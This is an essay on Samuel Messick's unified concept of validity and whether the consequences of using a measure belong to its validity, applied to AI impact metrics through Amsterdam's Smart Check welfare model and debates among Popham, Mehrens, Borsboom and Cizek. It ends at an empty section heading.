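# Messick's unified validity and AI impact metrics: do the consequences of using a metric belong to its validity?

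## What validity means and what an AI impact metric measures

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the standard for judging whether a score supports the conclusions and decisions people base on it. The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that judging validity includes appraising the social consequences of interpreting and using scores. AI researchers have since applied this idea to the metrics in AI audits, such as a fairness score for a hiring program or a carbon footprint for a chatbot. Testing specialists still disagree about whether consequences belong to validity, and some hold that a measurement can be entirely valid and still do harm when somebody uses it badly.

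Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a practical example of the question. The city built it to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with the city's cooperation in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In early tests, the model wrongly selected applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. City staff then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted during training, and the gap nearly vanished. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," the manager of the pilot, Paul de Koning, recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Investigations went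 up, the model found faulty applications no better than caseworkers had, and it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Reweighting had also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

A fairness score came out well, city officials acted on it, and some people ended up worse off. Whether the score was invalid or the city misused a sound one depends on what "valid" covers and on which of several things "consequence" means.

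### Scores, constructs and validity

Messick uses "score" to mean any summary of regularities observed with a test, a questionnaire or a similar procedure. A score can describe groups, objects and institutions as well as people, and his examples include school dropout rates. This breadth lets people apply his theory to software. The construct is the attribute that a score should reflect, such as reading ability or fairness in hiring. A teacher cannot observe reading ability directly and has to infer it from a pupil's answers, and the inference can be wrong.

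The mainstream definition of validity, from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Three American professional associations publish the *Standards* jointly. *Evaluating test validity*, by the education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016), presents the definition as a consensus that combines interpretation and use. Validation is gathering and weighing the evidence. On this definition, it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for what. The same mathematics marks might be good evidence that a pupil has mastered the school curriculum but poor evidence that she will cope with a university course, so each conclusion needs its own support.

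For the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists treated validity as a correlation between test scores and some outside measure, the criterion, as Shaw and Crisp (2011) recount in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. An entrance test was valid if it predicted later marks. By the 1950s psychologists had added content validity, which concerns how well the questions sample the subject matter, and construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed in 1955 for attributes that nobody can observe directly. Testers then chose whichever kind suited the test. Criterion validity offered no way to validate the criterion itself. Content validity relied on the judgement of experts who sometimes had a stake in the test, and it did not involve test scores. By the 1980s many theorists regarded construct validity as the general case, with correlations and content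 reviews as evidence for it, and Messick built his unified view on that basis.

Messick named two main threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of the construct. For example, if an algebra test consists entirely of ready-written equations, it does not test whether pupils can set up an equation from a described situation, so a high mark shows less about their algebra than the test's name suggests. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary because of something outside the construct. If a mathematics test is full of long, difficult passages, the marks partly reflect reading ability, and pupils who calculate well but read poorly get low marks. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this term to tests of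 how well people work with AI, where a candidate may simply copy the AI's answer.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct the tester has chosen. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers had counted the same skill as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Such disputes are over the definition of the construct, and data on the scores alone cannot settle them.

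A score can lead to harm without either threat being present. A low mark may be accurate even if the pupil got it because nobody taught her algebra. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), part of a report on high-stakes testing in American schools, treats such harm as a problem of teaching or social policy and holds the test's users, not its makers, responsible.

### Audits and impact metrics

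An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the people and procedures around it, against stated expectations and with the aim of holding someone to account. This definition closely follows one by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, also cites. Audits differ widely in scope, and some test only a single model. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), Galdón-Clavell audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, covering staff discretion and employers' decisions as well as the software that shortlists candidates. Amsterdam's own bias test was not an audit by Birhane's definition, because the city was checking itself. The analysis by Lighthouse Reports comes closer, although privacy law meant the newsroom had to rely on the city to run the calculations and send back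 totals.

Work on AI evaluation already uses the vocabulary of testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, calls on auditors to safeguard the construct validity of their evaluations. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, go further and treat all evaluation of these systems as social science measurement. They include a system's capabilities, behaviours and impacts among the things to measure, for example whether it causes users to feel harmed.

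An impact metric is a number that measures an effect of an AI system on people or the environment. The two kinds that matter most here are fairness scores and footprints. A fairness score compares outcomes or errors between groups of people. For example, Amsterdam's first model flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 percent of Dutch ones, which is a difference in outcomes. It wrongly flagged 17.68 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 percent of all Dutch ones, which is a difference in errors. The city chose to equalise the share of wrongful flags, reasoning that every group should bear the same burden of needless investigation. A footprint estimates the energy or water a system consumes, or the carbon its use emits, per unit of use, such as one question to a chatbot.

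Energy is a physical quantity with an agreed unit, but fairness is a contested construct, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Of the Dutch applicants whom Amsterdam's first model flagged, 39.60 percent had done nothing to warrant it, compared with 33.33 percent of the flagged non-Dutch applicants. By that comparison, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

### Three things that people call consequences

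A school test measures something about a pupil, and the consequences of using it come afterwards. An impact metric already measures effects on people or the environment, so "the consequences of an impact metric" can refer to three different things, all of which occur in the Amsterdam case.

An impact metric measures *effects of the system*, which are what the AI system does to people or the environment. When Smart Check flagged an application in the live pilot, investigators could request the applicant's bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the home, and payments the household needed might come late. The city's fairness score measured how the unnecessary part of this burden was distributed across different groups.

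*Costs of measuring* are the effects of producing the measurement. To find out which flags were mistaken, the city had experts reinvestigate the applications that the first model selected, in a trial without consequences for the applicants. The burden here was mainly staff time. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, but those sums cover far more than the bias tests. In other settings the burden falls on more vulnerable people. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The people who must read and label the output may burn out from excessive training and trial rounds, or face distressing material without fair pay or support.

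*Consequences of the metric* are what happens when people interpret a score and act on it, and they are the consequences Messick wrote about. In Amsterdam, an unequal score led staff to reweight the training data, which widened the gap for parents. The improved score then allowed the pilot to go ahead. Bad scores from the pilot led the city to end it in November 2023 and return the work to caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, the caseworkers' own decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. A metric can therefore have consequences when it leads people to stop a project as well as when it leads them to continue.

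These categories sort causes, and one harm can have more than one cause. A woman whom Smart Check flagged during the pilot, and whom investigators then troubled without reason, suffered an effect of the system. She also suffered a consequence of the metric, because the team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias, and the favourable score allowed it to continue. It is harder to establish whether that score was at fault. Lighthouse Reports suspects that a threshold set too low explains the excess of flags, but it cannot similarly explain why the bias changed direction. The earlier test may have been a poor guide to live applications, which would be a defect in the measurement.

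The parents' case is easier to reason about. After the story appeared, a city spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. If the construct was fairness to welfare applicants in general, the score left out part of it, which is ordinary construct underrepresentation. If the construct was only an equal burden across nationalities, the score may have reflected it well, and the parents' loss came from what the city did to improve the score. The validity question in the Amsterdam case therefore depends mostly on which construct the city meant when it called the model fair.

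Writing on AI often conflates the different meanings. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) introduces consequential validity, the common label for Messick's idea, with the sentence "Consequential validity considers impact." It goes on to discuss how a measure affects people's understanding of the thing measured, but a reader used to AI audits could easily take "impact" to mean the harm that the system does. Wallach and colleagues use the same label for two different concerns. One is annotators' burnout, which results from the work of measuring. The other is a possible consequence of the metric, that someone might use the scores to suppress demeaning text and so censor legitimate output, such as help for members of the demeaned groups in writing about their own lives.

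This separation removes much of the disagreement. Few people would deny that a system's effects bear on the validity of an impact metric, because those effects are the construct the metric is meant to measure. A footprint presented as total environmental impact is a poor measure of that impact if it omits water. The burdens of measuring raise ethical questions, but an annotator's exhaustion makes a score less accurate only if it makes the labels worse. The hard dispute is over whether the consequences of using the metric also bear on its validity.

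Specialists hold three views on whether the consequences of using a score belong to its validity. On Messick's unified view, evidence about what a score means and evidence about what follows from its use form one judgement of validity. On the narrow view, validity concerns only what a score means or measures, and the consequences of using it need a separate judgement. On the use-centred view, which Shepard shares with the measurement theorist Michael Kane and the testing *Standards*, validity covers the claims people make for a proposed use, including claims about its benefits.

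## Messick's argument that consequences are part of validity

In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Messick separated two questions about a test. The scientific question is whether the test measures what people take it to measure, and testers answer it with psychometric evidence. The ethical question is whether a proposed use of the test is appropriate, and testers answer it by appraising the possible social consequences. He brought both questions under one concept in "Validity", his chapter for the 1989 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. By 1993, in *Foundations of Validity*, he was calling construct validity, broadly conceived, the whole of validity, for practical as well as scientific purposes. He defended this position, and narrowed it in places, in his 1995 article and in two papers of 1998, the year he died.

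### How the argument runs

Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning somebody gives to test scores, and to any action that this meaning implies, rather than to the test itself. His reason was that scores depend on the people who answer the questions and on the setting, as well as on the questions. He discusses Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either remedial algebra or calculus. The claim that a student answered 9 of 30 questions correctly needs little defence. But the college needs grounds for its interpretation that she is not ready for calculus, and for the action of sending her to the remedial course.

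Shepard reports that by the early 1990s most theorists agreed that testers validate interpretations, not tests. Messick's 1989 definition went further, covering the "adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". Much of the later dispute is about the word "actions", since accepting it means agreeing that validity concerns what people do with a score as well as what they conclude from it.

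Interpretations also carry values. Messick found these in the name of the construct, in the theory behind it, and in wider ideologies, such as views of what a learner is. In a 1980 article he pointed out that a scale labeled from "flexibility" to "rigidity" could equally be labeled from "confusion" to "control". The answers and the arithmetic would be the same, but a teacher who reads that a child is flexible will probably treat her differently from one who reads that she is confused. Some measurement specialists complained that values overburdened the concept of validity. Messick replied that values had always been part of what scores mean, and that his framework only opened them to debate. This is hard to deny, but it does not yet make consequences part of validity. A critic can agree that "intelligence" is a flattering word and still hold that whether a score reflects intelligence is a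 matter of fact.

To get from values to consequences, Messick relied on the nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 term for the set of lawlike relations that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A construct gets much of its meaning from these relations, and researchers test a measure of it by checking them. Scores on a measure of impulse control, for example, should rise between childhood and early adulthood, and if they do not, something is wrong with the measure or with the theory. Messick counted the intended results of acting on a score among these relations. If the algebra test measures readiness for calculus, students with low marks should do better in calculus if they take the remedial course first than if they go straight in. If they don't, the college has reason to doubt its interpretation of the score, although the remedial course may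 simply be bad.

He then made the same claim about unintended results. He argued that they too are strands in the network, and that testers have to take them into account when they interpret scores as well as when they use them. Suppose that the remedial course unexpectedly fills up with students who did well in mathematics at schools abroad. The likely explanation is that long word problems in the test were measuring English, so the unintended outcome has exposed construct-irrelevant variance that the test writers had missed.

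This step in Messick's argument shows only that any consequence might turn out to be evidence about what scores mean, though its wording suggests that every consequence is. Intended results follow from the theory of the construct, so their absence counts against the theory or the measure. Unintended results do not follow from the theory, and some have nothing to do with it. If a school publishes its reading scores and nearby house prices go up, the rise is a consequence of how people used the scores, but it is not evidence of whether the scores reflect reading ability.

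Messick also argued from the job a test does. Testers had long asked how well a test does the job people use it for, and Edward Cureton opened the validity chapter in the handbook's 1951 edition with that question. Messick therefore found it ironic that theorists had paid so little attention to consequences. He argued that nobody can say how well a test does its job without looking at what its use brings about, and whether those results serve the purpose of the testing and fit with other social values. On this argument, every consequence of using a test matters, whether or not it reveals anything about the construct. The argument from the network covers only consequences that bear on meaning, and much of the disagreement over what Messick meant comes from this difference.

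### The four-cell matrix and the six aspects

Messick laid out his framework as a table with four cells. *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests* (1981) already has the idea behind it: a test has two functions, interpretation and use, and testers must judge both evidence and consequences for each. The 1995 version looks like this:

| | Test interpretation | Test use |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential basis** | Construct validity | Construct validity + relevance and utility |
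| **Consequential basis** | Construct validity + value implications | Construct validity + relevance and utility + value implications + social consequences |

In the college's case, the evidential basis of interpretation is the evidence that the marks reflect algebra. To use the marks for placement, the college also needs evidence of relevance (that algebra matters for success in calculus) and of utility (that the benefits of testing at this college outweigh its costs). The consequential basis of interpretation concerns the values implied by the college's vocabulary. A label such as "remedial" suggests something about a student's general ability, and the college has to ask whether an algebra mark can support that. The consequential basis of use adds the social consequences, such as who ends up in the remedial course and whether they finish their degrees.

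Messick recommended appraising these consequences against the alternatives. A college might look at students' earlier coursework instead of giving a test, and an employer might train people instead of selecting them. In Amsterdam the alternative to Smart Check was the judgement of caseworkers, which had biases of its own, so the model's record is hard to judge without theirs. He also wanted testers to look at a proposed use from several value positions, to guard against what he called "the tyranny of unexposed and unexamined values". He included potential consequences as well as actual ones, though with some trepidation, because forecasting is difficult. Anticipating an outcome helps testers decide which side effects to monitor and gives them time to prevent harm.

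Construct validity appears in every cell of Messick's matrix, and the requirements accumulate from the top left to the bottom right, which is why he called the matrix progressive. He admitted that its distinctions were fuzzy, because social consequences are a form of evidence and interpreting a score is already a way of using it. Shepard objected that testers who work through the requirements in this order typically never get to consequences.

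The 1995 article also divides construct validity into six aspects, which Messick offered as general criteria for all educational and psychological measurement:

- content: the tasks are relevant to the construct, represent it well and are of good technical quality;
- substantive: a theory explains the responses, and there is evidence that people really use the mental processes it describes;
- structural: the way answers combine into a score matches the structure of the construct;
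- generalizability: the interpretation holds across groups of people, settings and tasks;
- external: scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts, and to the outcomes that matter for the proposed use;
- consequential: the value implications of the scores and the actual and potential consequences of using them, especially where these point to sources of invalidity connected with bias, fairness and distributive justice.

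Messick used the list to look for gaps in validity arguments, including Kane's analysis of the algebra test. Kane had examined seven assumptions behind the placement decision but not explicitly asked whether a single total was the right kind of score. A total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Separate scores for each prerequisite skill might place students better and would show the college what to teach them.

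### Which bad consequences count

Messick explicitly denied that a test is invalid just because its use does harm: "it is not that adverse social consequences of test use render the use invalid". Harm caused by construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance is a measurement problem, and testers have to investigate it as part of validation. If the scores describe people accurately and harm still follows, it is a social policy problem.

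Two students at the college might therefore suffer the same harm, an extra term's fees and a later degree, with different implications for the test. One knows algebra but could not follow the English of the questions, so her loss counts against the validity of the placement. The other never learned algebra, so her low score was accurate, though her loss may still be a good reason to change the college's fees or the schools in her district.

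The rule requires testers to trace causes, which is often difficult. In *Test Validity*, one of the 1998 papers, Messick explained why they should try anyway. Every test underrepresents its construct to some degree and contains some irrelevant variance, but its makers usually do not know the details or think them too small to matter. When one of these flaws turns out to cause serious harm, both the interpretation of the scores and their intended use need to change. Consequences therefore affect how much imperfection in a measure is acceptable, and deciding how much to accept is a judgement of value as well as of fact. An ambiguous question that nobody would worry about in a classroom quiz may be unacceptable in a test that decides who can practise medicine.

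Messick also excluded the consequences of misuse from construct validity. If an employer picks gardeners by their algebra marks, testers learn nothing about what the marks mean from what happens to the applicants. The exclusion assumes that testers can tell legitimate use from misuse, but validation is partly meant to establish whether a use is legitimate. Picking gardeners this way is plainly misuse, but it is much less clear whether a college misuses its algebra test by using it to place students who learned mathematics in another language.

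Messick refused to recognise "consequential validity" as a separate type, because adding it to the old list of content, criterion and construct validity would let a tester report good content validity and leave the consequences to somebody else. He also thought that nobody could appraise consequences in isolation, because one has to know what a score means to tell whether a defect in it caused an outcome. The label spread anyway, and the education scholar Robert Orton used it in the title of *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity* (1998).

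### Within-group norming

A harmful consequence does not by itself make a score invalid, and Messick held that a desirable consequence does not make one valid. His example was within-group norming, the practice of reporting a person's score relative to their own group. The best-known case is the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used in the 1980s to refer job seekers to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so few of them would have been referred if the service had ranked everyone on one scale and referred the highest scorers first. The service instead converted each score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. In an invented example, a score might beat 80 percent of Black applicants but only 45 percent of "everyone else". A Black applicant and a white applicant with identical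 answers would then be reported to the employer with scores of 80 and 45.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the practice was unlawful discrimination, and the Labor Department asked the National Research Council for a study. The council's panel concluded in its 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, that the battery predicted job performance only modestly, and that the groups differed less in job performance than in test scores. As a result, among people who would have done a job well, unadjusted scores would screen out a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants. The panel recommended that the service keep adjusting scores for referral and also report a score on a common scale to show each applicant's chance of performing above average. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 instead banned adjusting employment test scores by race.

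Messick described such adjustments as a deliberate use of construct-irrelevant variance to produce desired social consequences. Race is not one of the aptitudes the battery was meant to measure, yet within-group norming made the reported score depend on it. He held that this distorts the meaning of the construct, and that psychologists should distinguish the procedure from valid assessment and from uses that rely on valid assessment. He called the procedure controversial but did not say that governments should never adopt it. A government may have good reasons to want more Black applicants referred, but those reasons do not make the adjusted percentile a better measure of aptitude.

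The case is less clear-cut than his treatment implies, because the panel's argument was partly about measurement. Employers care about job performance, and if that is the construct, aptitude tests leave out much of it. An employer who reads the unadjusted percentiles as a forecast of performance will overestimate the difference between the groups. Part of the harm to Black applicants then comes from construct underrepresentation, which makes it a validity problem by Messick's own rule. Shepard similarly argues that the verdict on employment tests depends on whether the prediction leaves out only random error or relevant qualities that nobody measured.

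The adjustment raises the reported scores of a whole group, but an employer still learns nothing about a particular applicant's diligence or experience, which the battery does not measure. On Messick's account, the remedy for underrepresentation is to measure more of the construct. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998), he likewise made the fairness of a test depend on comparable construct validity across groups, so a score must mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Equal numbers of referrals would not show that a test meets this requirement.

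### A strong and a restricted reading

Messick's texts support two readings. On the strong reading, consequences are part of what validity is, so a validity judgement that omits them is incomplete however well people understand the scores. On the restricted reading, consequences only prompt testers to look for construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. If testers find neither, the consequences have no further bearing on validity.

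The 1995 article supports the strong reading with its broad definition of validity, which summarises both the evidence for interpreting and using scores and the consequences of doing so. It ends by stating that "validity and values are one imperative, not two". The most explicit passage is in the 1989 chapter. Messick wrote there that even when harm follows from valid interpretation and use, an appraisal of the "functional worth" of the testing should take account of all its results, intended or not, including effects on institutions and society. He called this kind of evaluation "a key aspect of the validation of test use".

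Messick's rule about the source of harm, which assigns other harms to social policy, supports the restricted reading. So does his 1998 explanation that unanticipated consequences are validity evidence because they "signal that we may have been incomplete or off-target".

The two positions differ when an accurate test leads to bad outcomes. Suppose the college's algebra marks are sound, but the remedial course is so poor that many students who take it give up on their degrees. On the restricted reading, the college has a valid placement test and a bad course. On the strong reading, it cannot validate its use of the test until it deals with the course.

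The restricted reading fits more of what Messick wrote after 1989 and best explains his statement that harm does not by itself invalidate a use. But it cannot account for the passage on functional worth. One could try to reconcile the reading with the passage by treating consequences as a signal when interpreting a score, but counting all of them when deciding whether to use it. A use could then be judged bad on balance without being invalid, and Messick did not say what to call such a use. Gregory Cizek, a measurement specialist who defends the narrow view, has accused Messick of contradicting himself.

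Benefits are also hard to fit into the restricted reading. Advocates of performance assessment, in which pupils do realistic tasks such as writing an essay or assembling a portfolio, promised that it would improve teaching and learning. Messick wanted evidence of this improvement as part of validation. Without it, the case for using the assessment would be weaker, even if nobody had found a flaw in the scores.

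### Markus's challenge

In a 1998 article in *Social Indicators Research*, the psychologist Keith Markus asked whether anyone could complete Messick's synthesis, which joined evidence and consequences, and with them facts and values, in one judgement. People settle disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values. Two researchers who dispute whether the algebra test measures English can run a study. But if they agree on the facts and one cares most about graduation rates while the other cares most about standards in the calculus course, further study of the test won't resolve their disagreement. A validity judgement that includes consequences therefore seems to depend on whose values go into it.

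Messick accepted this in his reply. He wrote that values both derive from the meaning of scores and contribute to it, so different value perspectives may lead to "different validities of interpretation and use for the same scores". He still held that validity is a property of inferences about what scores mean. But if validity varies with values, a claim that a use is valid is incomplete unless the speaker says which values it assumes.

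Mark Reckase (1998), in *The Interaction of Values and Validity Assessment*, rejected the starting point. He pictured constructs, tests and applications as lines in a space of many dimensions and treated evaluating validity as comparing those lines. In his view, a researcher's values make no difference to the comparison, so Messick's synthesis needs no completion. Reckase's picture is persuasive once the lines are in place, but values affect the earlier decision about where the line for the construct runs, for example whether mathematical ability includes explaining a solution.

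Orton used Messick's own distinction to argue for separation. People can be puzzled about a test because they know too little or because their values conflict, and he thought each kind of puzzle needs a different kind of answer. Physicists understand electrons well, but that does not settle whether the state should execute a murderer by electrocution. Praising schoolchildren is morally uncontroversial, yet researchers do not fully understand how it affects achievement. Orton associated the evidential basis with technical questions and the consequential basis with moral ones, and warned that testers who mix them may end up treating people as things. Messick had taken a similar position in 1979. Markus answered Messick, Reckase and two other commentators in *Validity, facts, and values sans closure* (1998), and the dispute remains unresolved.

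### Scores that describe institutions

Messick's theory can extend to AI metrics because he let scores describe objects and institutions as well as people, but his rule about harm needs some adaptation first. He worded it for people who get low scores because a test keeps them from showing their competence, so the person scored is also the person harmed.

A dropout rate describes a school, but its use can affect pupils. Suppose a school lowers its rate by recording dropouts as transfers to other schools. The school gets a good score, and the pupils who dropped out lose the help that a bad score might have brought them. The cause is still construct underrepresentation, because the rate omits some dropouts. But here the harm comes from a score that is too favourable, and it affects people who were not scored. Similarly, Amsterdam's fairness score described a computer model, but its use affected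 welfare applicants.

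## The narrow view: accuracy is one question, use is another

In 1997 the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* devoted a special issue to consequences and validity, a dispute that Newton and Baird (2016), in *The great validity debate*, trace to the late 1980s. The American education researcher James Popham stated the narrow view in the title of his article, which called consequential validity the "right concern" but the "wrong concept". On this view, people who make and use tests should worry about what testing does to pupils, but they should not call that worry validity.

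*A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008), a column for teachers, defines validity as the accuracy of an inference about a test-taker, drawn from a score. Suppose a fifth-grade pupil answers 30 of 40 questions correctly on a reading test. Her teacher might infer that she has mastered about 75 percent of the skills on the test, or that she did better than 89 percent of the district's fifth-graders. The school cannot change how accurate either inference is by what it does next, whether it gives her extra lessons or makes her repeat the year.

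This definition still leaves room to object to many harmful uses. School authorities also use pupils' scores to judge teachers. Popham calls this a second-step inference because it concerns why the scores are high or low as well as what the pupils know. Scores may accurately show what pupils have learned but depend so much on family circumstances that nobody can tell from them how well the pupils were taught. A district that dismisses teachers over such scores is relying on an unsupported inference, and Popham can call that inference invalid without mentioning the harm to the teachers. He complained that the 1999 edition of the testing *Standards* gave no guidance on the evidence that second-step inferences need.

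### Mehrens and the prostate test

In the 1997 exchange, William Mehrens, a measurement specialist at Michigan State University, used the example of the PSA test, which measures a protein from the prostate gland in a man's blood. A high level can be a sign of cancer. Mehrens argued that whether a high reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from the consequences of any treatment that follows, and that it would be unwise to mix the two. According to the journal editorial *On Consequential Validity*, he also distinguished taking a patient's temperature from deciding what to do about it.

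*Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, slide notes from the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the main national school tests in the United States, gives a harsher version. Suppose that a new cancer test is very accurate, and that many people who test positive kill themselves. The test's developers have a duty to look out for such effects, but the suicides don't make the test any worse at detecting cancer.

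Medical writing of the time fits Mehrens's separation. LeFevre (1998), in *Prostate Cancer Screening*, noted that screening often finds cancers that may be slow and unaggressive, and that radiation or surgery for them can do a man considerable harm. In such a case the screening result is accurate, but the treatment harms the patient. Watching the cancer instead would have spared him that harm without changing the accuracy of the result.

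Accuracy itself is less straightforward in this example. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (1996) reported that high readings detected more than 80 percent of cancers in men without symptoms in some studies, but as few as 29 percent under other screening protocols. About a quarter of men with a benign enlargement of the prostate and no cancer also had high readings. These are errors in detecting cancer, and a researcher can count them without knowing what treatment anybody received. But a patient may care less about whether he has any cancer than about whether he has one that will hurt him. If that is the construct, a high reading from a man with a harmless tumour is misleading. Doctors have to choose between these constructs, and they choose with treatment in mind. Mehrens can accept this, because once they have chosen a construct, a botched operation does not change whether the reading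 reflected it.

Researchers who separate accuracy from use can still study use. Mehrens disliked the term "consequential validity", but the following year *Consequences of Assessment* (Mehrens, 1998) reviewed the research on how American state testing programmes affected schools. In one survey, 43 states had named better instruction as a purpose of their tests, but Mehrens found the evidence that they achieved it scarce and equivocal. Critics said multiple-choice tests narrowed what teachers taught, but few studies supported this, and some research had found that the tests had little influence on which topics teachers chose. Supporters of performance assessment also had little evidence. By one count, under 5 percent of the literature on it cited any data. Mehrens repeated Reckase's warning that to call something a consequence is to claim that the testing caused it, which most of the studies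 could not establish. That difficulty remains whether or not consequences count as part of validity.

Most testers are less diligent than Mehrens. *On Consequential Validity* suggests that this is because they think of the test as a set of questions, and so take no responsibility for what happens after the scoring. If so, a narrow definition of validity might make matters worse. But by then the *Standards* had defined validity in terms of proposed uses for years, and most developers still ignored consequences, so the broader definition has not solved the problem either.

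### A causal definition

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity without reference to inferences or uses. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale is valid for weight because people have weight, and heavier people push the needle further. Validity is then a property of the test itself, whether or not anyone has evidence for it, whereas Popham and Messick attach validity to what people conclude from scores. If general intelligence did not exist, no test could be valid for it, however well the scores predicted school marks.

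In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separated what it means for a test to be valid from how to know whether it is, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. They called the last an ethical question and thought theorists had neglected the first. The commentary *Whose consensus is it anyway* (2012) similarly traces many of the field's conceptual problems to the two meanings of "validity". In one of them, calling a test valid is a factual claim that it measures what it purports to measure.

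Borsboom and colleagues admit that their definition "covers less ground". Under it, a valid test can still be unreliable, biased or poor at predicting anything. A scale whose readings vary by two kilos between weighings is unreliable, and one that reads three kilos too high for tall people is biased. Even a perfect scale may be little help to a doctor in predicting who will have a heart attack, but all three are valid for measuring weight. For the wider judgement, they suggested another term, such as "overall quality".

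Shepard objects that real scores have several causes. Someone's score on an intelligence test may depend on intelligence and also on how much practice the person has had with similar questions. She argues that the causal definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores, which practically never happens in the social sciences. But the definition requires only that the attribute make a difference to scores, which opens it to a stronger objection. Cancer does raise PSA levels, so the PSA test is valid for cancer by this definition, but a doctor who knows this still doesn't know how often a high reading comes from a harmless enlargement. Borsboom and colleagues would want someone to find out, but they wouldn't treat that as a question of validity. Their definition is clear, but it makes calling a test "valid" weak praise.

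### Cizek's two questions

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek separates the question of what a test's scores mean from the question of whether people should use them for a particular purpose. He calls work on the first question validation and work on the second justification of use. For a state biology exam at the end of a high-school course, validation concerns whether the scores reflect mastery of the biology curriculum, while justification of use concerns whether the state should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail.

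Cizek argues that evidence on one question cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. Suppose experts find that the exam covers the curriculum well. The state needs this finding, because it could hardly deny diplomas over an exam that did not measure biology, but the finding gives it no reason to make biology a condition of graduating. If the diploma rule persuades more pupils to stay in school, that is a reason to keep the rule, but it is not evidence that the exam matches the curriculum. Cizek concludes that the two questions are separable and that nobody can combine the answers into the single judgement Messick asked for.

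Messick accepted part of this, since he refused to let the good results of within-group norming count towards the validity of the adjusted scores. Cizek's further claim, that nobody can combine the answers, is weaker, because two requirements can belong to one verdict even though neither makes up for the other. An official who issues driving licences needs to know that the applicant can see and knows the traffic rules, and perfect eyesight does not excuse ignorance of the rules. Cizek's own procedure ends in a verdict of this type. Testers first check what the scores mean. If the evidence is good enough, they evaluate the proposed use, and in deciding whether to use the test they weigh the evidence about meaning together with the evidence about use. Cizek can consistently deny only that this is a verdict about validity.

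Cizek also argues that no integrated judgement of the kind Messick described has ever appeared. Shepard answers that he is looking for it in a single publication when it takes a programme of research. Her examples include the National Research Council's study of the General Aptitude Test Battery and a 1982 study, which Messick helped to lead, of IQ tests for placing children in special education. The 1982 panel examined both how the tests worked and how well the special classes taught children. She concedes that complete cases are uncommon, and Cizek can fairly ask why a standard meant for every test has produced so few. But the shortage does not support his own procedure, because his article gives no finished example of that either.

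Shepard also doubts that testers can settle the meaning of scores before they know the use. Cizek asks whether scores on American college admission tests measure high-school preparation for success in college, and separately whether colleges should use them for admission. Shepard points out that the construct already includes the use. If students with high scores still needed a remedial writing course, that would count against both that interpretation of the scores and their use for admission. Similarly, experts who compare a test with the curriculum have to know which curriculum. A state that wants to track its schools' progress towards new standards needs a test that matches those standards, but to withhold diplomas it needs a test that matches what pupils actually learned, which may be the old standards.

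Her examples show that a test's purpose helps determine its construct, but not that the test's consequences bear on its validity. The state chooses the old or the new curriculum before any pupil takes the exam. It can then find out how well the scores reflect mastery of that curriculum without knowing how many pupils lose their diplomas.

Cizek wants testers to answer questions of use with methods from programme evaluation, the field that judges whether a school scheme or a public service is worth having. Evaluators state the intended use, identify the people it affects, choose questions and gather data on them. They have methods for comparing costs with benefits, and experience of disputes where some parties negotiate better than others. Cizek suggests four kinds of evidence: the consequences of testing, its costs, the alternatives to it, and its basic fairness, including whether pupils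 had a chance to learn the material and whether the effects differ between groups. He fears that, without such methods, those with the loudest voices and the most money will decide how people use tests. Shepard's side also draws on programme evaluation, since Cronbach recast validation itself in those terms in 1988. The two sides therefore share much of their method, although Shepard leaves the cost of a test out of validity.

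If Amsterdam's city officials had used Cizek's scheme, they would have asked whether the improved fairness score reflected an equal burden of wrongful flags across nationalities, and then, separately, whether to let the model select real applications. To answer the second question, they would have had to consider leaving the work to caseworkers, as well as the effects on groups the score did not cover, such as parents. When the pilot manager said the project could continue because the model was fair, he or she inferred the answer to the second question from the answer to the first.

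### The golf-ball packers

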